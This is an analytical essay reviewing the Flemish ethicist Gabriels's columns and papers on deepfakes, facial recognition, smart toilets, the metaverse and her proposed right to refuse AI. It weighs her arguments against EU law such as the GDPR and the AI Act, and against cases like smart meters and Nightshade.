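In *Why deepfakes are a high concern crime*, an Innovation Origins column of 6 February 2021, Gabriels writes that people have feared losing the distinction between real and virtual since the web began. She argues that, because of deepfakes, this fear can no longer be dismissed as moral panic. Her main example is the Dutch newsreader Dionne Stax, whose face somebody put on another woman's body in a pornographic video in 2019. Gabriels expects the problem to last because making a deepfake takes less and less skill.

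The phrase "high concern crime" comes from University College London, where researchers ranked twenty criminal uses of AI and put fake audio and video at the top. Gabriels presents these as already in use by criminals, but according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes declared top AI threat*, the ranking was partly a forecast for the next fifteen years.

That forecast has held up well, as has Gabriels's warning about phone calls in which scammers use a synthetic voice to imitate an acquaintance and ask for money. In March 2025, Europol, the EU's police agency, warned that voice cloning and live video deepfakes were making fraud and blackmail worse (Fortune, 2025).

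Gabriels recommends doubt, drawing on the philosophers René Descartes and David Hume, because the senses can deceive. Doubt is sensible on the telephone if it leads to an action, such as hanging up and calling the acquaintance back. It is less useful to Stax, who is harmed even if every viewer knows that the video is fake. General doubt can also help a politician caught on a genuine recording to dismiss it as a deepfake. In a report on fake news, the Belgian Senate (2021) warned that foreign governments and extremist groups could use deepfakes to polarise society.

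The column proposes no law, but the EU has since adopted two that cover deepfakes. The AI Act requires organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Fraudsters will ignore this rule, and it doesn't apply to private individuals acting for themselves. A 2024 directive on violence against women is more relevant to the Stax case. By June 2027, member states must make it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent where this is likely to cause serious harm.

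### Cameras in the street and in the toilet

Gabriels's column *Facial recognition as the Manhattan Project of our time* appeared in Innovation Origins on 2 August 2020. It starts with American mathematicians who had called on colleagues to stop working with the police. They argued that biased data made facial recognition and crime prediction discriminatory, and that mathematicians' participation gave these practices a scientific appearance. The column refers to the Manhattan Project when discussing the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who concluded from it that scientists are responsible for what others do with their work, and refused to collaborate with the military. The title makes a stronger comparison than the text, which does not liken facial recognition to the atomic bomb.

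The column is mainly about conscience. Gabriels is struck by how readily people ask whether something is legal before they ask whether it is right. They also find ways to avoid asking whether it is right, as when a chief executive describes mass redundancies as saving the company. Hannah Arendt saw morality as a dialogue with oneself. Following her, Gabriels suggests that people might gain more from such dialogues than from new or revised laws.

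Gabriels's own example counts against this suggestion. Google gave up Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse military drone footage, after employees protested. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors. The engineers avoided complicity, which matters morally, but the technology still got built. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with Gabriels's worry, in the same year, that politicians underestimated the need for regulation.

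The law has achieved more on facial recognition. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned companies from scraping faces off the internet to build recognition databases. It also bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for cases such as missing persons and terrorist threats. Those exceptions are wide enough to leave much to the conscience of individual officers and engineers.

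*Smart toilets or Big Brother is watching from the smallest room*, published by Innovation Origins on 21 November 2020, discusses toilets that screen urine and stools for disease. Such a toilet has to identify the user. A fingerprint reader on the flush is easy to fool, because somebody else can flush, so researchers at Stanford University added a camera that recognises the user's anus. Gabriels asks what happens to the data and also raises a medical objection. Constant screening can cause needless worry and lead to further tests, which cost money and burden the health system, so the toilet is only worth having if there is evidence that it works.

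This is the best remedy in the columns because it gives a regulator or a buyer something to check. The privacy worry has also proved reasonable. *Smart toilets and data privacy* (2023) quotes Matthew Sparkes of New Scientist, who reported security experts' warnings that smart toilets could leak medical data. His report also included a question Gabriels had not asked, whether visitors consent to the camera. In October 2025 the American manufacturer Kohler began selling a $599 camera that clips onto the toilet bowl and identifies users by fingerprint. Kohler advertised end-to-end encryption, which normally means that the company itself can't see the data, but the software engineer Simon Fondrie-Teitler soon pointed out that Kohler could see it.

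### The metaverse

On 30 January 2022, three months after Facebook renamed itself Meta, Gabriels returned to the subject of the dissertation in Innovation Origins' *Anyone who rejects the metaverse will be dancing as avatars*. The article responds to a VRT report on the metaverse, a planned network of virtual worlds in which people would work, shop and meet. Entrepreneurs in the report praised the idea, while a Flemish couple in the street wanted nothing to do with it. Gabriels had heard both views in 2007, during the excitement over Second Life, and complained that the reporters had forgotten it.

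Gabriels considers both hype and rejection unhelpful and asks for a critical approach with some curiosity. But her column is more critical of the couple than of the entrepreneurs. She compares the couple to people the Dutch filmmaker Frans Bromet interviewed in 1998, none of whom saw a need for a mobile phone. When a television crew found them again in 2019, they all had smartphones. Gabriels predicts that within ten years the couple will probably be dancing with their grandchildren as avatars in a virtual club.

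The prediction could still come true by 2032, but that looks unlikely. Meta's virtual and augmented reality division has lost more than $70 billion since late 2020, and in January 2026 the company laid off about a tenth of the division's staff. Virtual clubs do exist, but Next Nature's *Welcome to the future of nightlife*, which presents the work of two artists who explore discos in virtual reality, suggests that they are more an art scene than a regular pastime for Flemish grandparents.

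The mobile phone was a misleading comparison because everybody already knew it had succeeded. Bromet could have asked people about plenty of other inventions they didn't want and never bought. Gabriels had a better precedent in the same column, since most people ignored Second Life in 2007 and never had cause to regret it. Gabriels also argued that Meta's 3.6 billion users would make joining easier, but WhatsApp is free and a headset costs hundreds of euros. The couple may have been right about what they would enjoy.

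## Generative AI and the right to refuse, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was free to try and needed no headset, and it spread in a way the metaverse never did. By the following summer Flemish newspapers were consulting Gabriels about generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound or video. On 21 June 2023 the popular daily Het Laatste Nieuws published a piece on the ethics of AI-generated portraits of four Flemish celebrities. Maastricht University's entry for the piece, *AI maakte portretten van 4 BV's* (2023), lists Gabriels as a contributor. The headline quotes someone saying that "What is real?" is becoming a very pertinent question, but the entry doesn't identify the speaker.

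In February 2024 Gabriels also organised a panel discussion in a Maastricht cinema after a screening of *Hi, AI*, a documentary about people who live with humanoid robots, according to a panellist's *Talks and presentations* page. That October Gabriels and Judith van Lookeren Campagne, a researcher at the VUB, gave a conference talk that Maastricht University lists as "Chatbot Charley and Arendt's Political Theory". Gabriels continued to give interviews, and the university's register lists five media contributions in the five weeks from 29 December 2024. Gabriels does not appear to have taken a public position on companion chatbots, on the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, or on whether AI could cause human extinction.

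Gabriels's fullest public argument from these years is about whether people may say no to a technology at all.

### The essay for the Royal Flemish Academy

The Royal Flemish Academy of Belgium for Science and the Arts invited Helga Nowotny, a scholar of science and technology, to assess how AI was affecting science and society in Flanders. *AI als aanjager van verandering* ("AI as an agent of change") (Nowotny, Van Hoyweghen and Vandewalle, 2023) contains the resulting assessment and short responses from Flemish experts. Gabriels's response is titled *Moet er een recht op weigering zijn?* ("Should there be a right to refuse?").

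Gabriels begins with a report in Belgian newspapers on 20 October 2023 that Fluvius, which runs the electricity grid in Flanders, would for the first time take someone to court for refusing a smart meter. She admits that it is delicate to build on a case without knowing the facts behind it, but thinks it raises the pressing question of how far people's right to refuse a "smart" technology goes when they have a valid reason, for example that it invades their privacy.

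Although a smart meter mostly just measures electricity and sends off the readings, it is a good opening example for an essay about AI and the right to refuse. Detailed readings can show when a household is asleep or away, and a household that objects can't switch to another local grid, whereas someone who dislikes Facebook can close their account.

Gabriels doesn't think users are powerless. In 2011 an Austrian, Max Schrems, asked Facebook for all the data it held about him. European privacy law obliged the company to hand it over, and there turned out to be more than 1,200 pages. Gabriels concludes that a single person can expose the practices of a powerful global company. But Schrems was a law student at the time, and the request mattered mostly because of the complaints and lawsuits that followed. In 2015 and 2020 the EU's highest court struck down two successive arrangements under which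 companies had sent Europeans' data to the United States. Those rulings also protected people who had never heard of him. (Gabriels goes too far in writing that American companies may not pass on Europeans' personal data for commercial purposes without consent. EU law accepts other grounds as well, such as a contract.)

For Gabriels, refusing a technology can mean giving it up, but it can also mean obfuscation or adaptation. Obfuscation, an idea Gabriels takes from a 2015 book by Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, means hiding or blurring one's data so that it reveals less about the user. As for adaptation, the philosopher Ike Kamphof observed professional carers who used monitoring devices in ways the developers had not planned, partly to give patients more privacy. Gabriels adds that developers tend to think more about safety and independence than about physical privacy.

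Gabriels's other two examples involve confusing a machine. The Italian start-up Cap_able sells knitted clothes with patterns that make a street camera detect an animal instead of a person. Nightshade, a tool for artists, makes small changes to a digital picture that damage an image generator trained on it. Gabriels presents this as a defence against companies such as OpenAI, which "do not respect the copyright" of all the work they train on. Authors' and news publishers' combined copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

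Such tricks tend not to last. In 2025 Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that recognised pictures treated with Nightshade 99.98% of the time and could remove the protection. Makers of camera software can likewise train it on images of people in patterned jumpers. A company only has to defeat each trick once, and then the artist or pedestrian needs a new one.

Gabriels ends the essay by calling for more attention to a right to refuse certain kinds of AI in public infrastructure, and describes the possibility of refusing AI as a fundamental expression of people's agency and autonomy. Workers already have similar rights to refuse unsafe work and to strike. Gabriels leaves open what form a right to refuse AI should take.

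The two comparisons involve quite different rights. Under EU law, an employer may not penalise a worker who walks away from serious and immediate danger. This protects one person acting alone, but only if there is a good reason. Strikers need not be in danger, but a strike works because many people stop work at once, which costs the employer money. One household without a smart meter costs Fluvius almost nothing, so it resembles the lone worker more than the striker. Gabriels would then have to say who decides whether a reason is valid, which she does not do in the essay.

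The essay is also in some tension with the previous year's metaverse column, in which Gabriels was rather hard on a couple who wanted nothing to do with virtual worlds. She can defend their right to refuse and still think they are being short-sighted, but then the right can't depend on other people finding the refusal sensible.

### Between using and refusing

Gabriels developed the idea with two colleagues from Brussels for ETHICOMP, a computer ethics conference in Spain in March 2024. In *(Ref)using AI*, Gabriels, Verstrynge and Campagne (2024) object to dividing people into users and non-users. They write that digital inclusion policies used to recognise only people who took part and people who soon would.

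In 2003, the sociologist Sally Wyatt divided non-users into four groups. Resisters have never used a technology and don't want to, and rejecters have stopped by choice. The excluded have never been able to use it, and the expelled have lost access against their will. Wyatt's scheme covers only non-users, but Gabriels and colleagues are more interested in people who resist a technology while still using it, often because they can't avoid it.

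The paper lists nine practices: refusing, resisting, rejecting, obfuscation, fitting, tweaking, cheating, negotiating and protesting. Kamphof's carers, its example of fitting and tweaking, sometimes deliberately ignored the monitor when it contradicted what a patient had told them, because they thought patients had a right to their own version of events. The Academy essay does not include this detail. Ignoring the monitor is considerate but risky, because a patient may deny having fallen out of embarrassment, and a carer who believes the patient over the sensor could miss an injury.

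Cheating includes tying an activity tracker to the dog, or an employee using a gadget to keep a laptop looking busy. The paper's example of protest is a system that blocked people wearing Google Glass, which had a camera, from Wi-Fi networks. Google stopped selling the glasses to consumers in 2015, probably partly because bystanders disliked them, but Meta has since sold millions of camera glasses.

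The best example is a group of Dutch schools that negotiated jointly with Google and Zoom and got better privacy terms. They kept the software and refused only some of the conditions. The Dutch data protection authority had helped by warning in 2021 that schools might have to stop using Google's products if the privacy risks remained.

The list is useful as a description of what people do, but less so for working out a right, because no single right could cover all nine practices. A legislator might let people decline a meter, but is unlikely to protect employees who fake their working hours. Some of the practices are also useless against the electricity meter, the technology that started the discussion. Blurring its readings would usually be fraud, unless the household evened out its consumption with a home battery, which costs thousands of euros.

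The paper improves on the essay most in how it deals with money. Gabriels and colleagues point out that not everyone can afford Cap_able's clothes, and ask who has access to the means of refusing.

### Who pays when someone opts out

In California, the electricity company PG&E had already charged customers who refused a smart meter $75 at the start and $10 a month, with lower rates for poor households. The charge is fair in that refusers cover the cost of reading their meters by hand, but it also puts a price on privacy, which is the problem with the clothes. If the company spreads the cost over everyone's bill instead, poor households that accepted the new meter help to pay for richer ones that didn't.

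The Netherlands, where Gabriels works, found a solution with fewer drawbacks. In 2009 the Dutch Senate blocked a bill that would have made smart meters compulsory. The law that followed let households decline the meter, or accept it with remote reading switched off. The second option answers one of the questions at the end of Gabriels's essay quite well, because the household gets the device and refuses only to share its data. But grid operators need to know where solar panels and electric cars are straining the network, and they know less with every household that switches off remote reading.

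With AI, some people's refusal can harm others who never refused anything. From 2029, an EU regulation adopted in 2025 will let patients keep their health records out of research and the training of algorithms without giving a reason, although countries may override that choice for some public purposes. This is probably the closest European law has come to the right Gabriels describes. But if members of a minority with good reason to distrust the authorities opted out more often than others, medical AI would be trained on less data about that minority and might work worse for all its members, including those who shared their records.

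### What European law already grants

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people several partial rights to refuse. They can object when an organisation processes their data for its legitimate interests or for a public task, and the organisation must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. They can also refuse a fully automated decision with serious consequences, unless a law, a contract or their consent allows it. In December 2023, the month the Academy approved its report, the EU's highest court ruled that an automated credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

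These rights are limited. When Meta began training AI on European users' public posts in May 2025, it offered them a form to object, but anyone who missed it had in effect agreed. The right to object also doesn't apply where a law requires the organisation to process the data, so it may be of little use against a compulsory meter.

The AI Act, by contrast, sets stricter rules for systems that pose greater risks to society, according to the lawyers Klopper and Visser. Most of its duties fall on the companies that make AI and the organisations that use it. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply in full, organisations will have to tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them, and people will be able to ask for an explanation of its role.

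Neither law lets someone insist that an official decide without any help from AI. A right to refuse would add most to these laws here, because AI output usually informs a decision that a human then signs.

Artists have stronger legal protection than most people. A 2019 EU directive lets them opt their work out of commercial data mining, and the AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. The artists in Gabriels's essay therefore already had a legal way to refuse, but they may still prefer Nightshade, since it is very hard to find out what a company has trained its models on.

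### Refusing alone and refusing together

A right to refuse AI helps people least when they don't know it is being used on them. The parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal could not have refused an algorithm they had never heard of. Many also needed the money, so they could not have avoided the algorithm by turning down the benefit.

A lawsuit did help people in a similar position. The Dutch government had used a system called SyRI to search for welfare fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation went to court, and in February 2020 a judge in The Hague stopped the system because it violated the right to private life. Residents did not have to fill in a form to be protected. Gabriels's definition of refusal includes protest and lobbying, so the case supports the general idea but counts against relying on an individual right.

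Workers can also refuse as a group. In 2025 a committee of the American Association of University Professors, chaired by the information scholar Britt Paris, called for university staff to have more say over AI on campus and to be able to opt out. A lecturer who objects alone to software the university has bought may look difficult, but a union can make the objection a matter of working conditions. Collective refusal fits Gabriels's comparison with a strike better than anything in the essay itself.

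The case against refusal appears in the same Academy report. Nowotny and colleagues' first recommendation is a public campaign, "AI for citizens – citizens for AI", to help people use AI in their daily lives and understand its limits. They reason that people who understand a technology can better influence it. This has some merit, since someone who has never used a chatbot will find it harder to judge where a school or a hospital should allow one. But a campaign that only teaches people how to use AI treats adoption as the norm, which is what Wyatt warned against. The campaign could also teach people how to object to the use of their data, which would serve Gabriels's purpose too.

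Two other Flemish commentators look beyond individual refusal for a remedy. Walter Daelemans, who studies language and computers at the University of Antwerp, argues in the report by Nowotny and colleagues that society should put more money into public AI research instead of trying to hold it back. He wants public researchers to build tools that detect and fight unwanted AI-generated content, and to have open models as capable as the commercial ones. In 2023 he wrote that the threat of extinction from superhuman intelligence still seemed far off, a judgement that looks less safe after three years of very fast progress. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, is more worried about power. In *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, an interview with the weekly Knack (Hulstaert, 2026), he says that a few billionaires largely determine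 what our future looks like, and that AI threatens to undermine the foundations of democracy. Gabriels starts from the household or patient who has a reason to say no, which makes her argument easier to apply to everyday life. If Coeckelbergh is right about the billionaires, however, restraining them will take much more than individual refusals, and Daelemans's public models would at least give people something else to use.

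### Research on the AI Act, monitoring and Smartschool

Gabriels's research since 2023 deals with some of the same problems. According to Maastricht University, Gabriels studies the moral ideas underlying the AI Act as part of REMIT, a European project on technology and international cooperation that runs until 2027. These ideas bear directly on refusal, because ranking systems by risk assumes that somebody can estimate the harm, whereas a person may object to a harmless camera because they don't want to be watched.

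The second project, Moral Monitoring, runs from 2025 to 2028 on a personal grant from the Dutch Research Council. Gabriels is examining how parents use smart devices to watch over young children, and how adults use such devices to look after ageing parents. The project builds on the concept of technomoral change, which means that new technology alters people's moral norms. If most parents come to track their children, for example, a parent who doesn't may start to look careless.

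The right to refuse is hard to apply within families. A toddler can't refuse monitoring, so the person doing the monitoring decides. An elderly parent can refuse, but may accept a sensor in the bedroom to reassure a worried daughter or avoid a nursing home. A legal right gives little protection against that kind of pressure.

Gabriels is also vice-chair of the independent advisory council of Smartschool, an online platform that many Flemish schools use for marks, homework and messages. Smartschool is developing an AI tool with the IT company Cegeka, the public school network GO! and Hasselt University. The tool looks for unusual signs that a pupil is falling behind and discreetly warns the school early. Hasselt University says its part of the work builds on advice from the council. A council gives advice collectively, so this doesn't show what Gabriels herself thinks of the tool.

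UHasselt organises workshops with teachers, other school staff and pupils at the start of the project, and teachers help evaluate the prototype and the final product. This is close to the ethics by design that Gabriels had been recommending since 2019. An early warning could get a struggling child help before the exams. It could also be wrong, or lead a teacher to expect less of the child, and teachers are well placed to notice both problems.

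The workshops use a Dutch method called guidance ethics, which focuses more on how to introduce a technology responsibly than on whether to introduce it. Participants might decide who sees a warning, or how long the school keeps it. The method is less useful to a family that wants no automatic warnings about its child. That family can't easily choose a different platform, because the school has chosen one for everybody.
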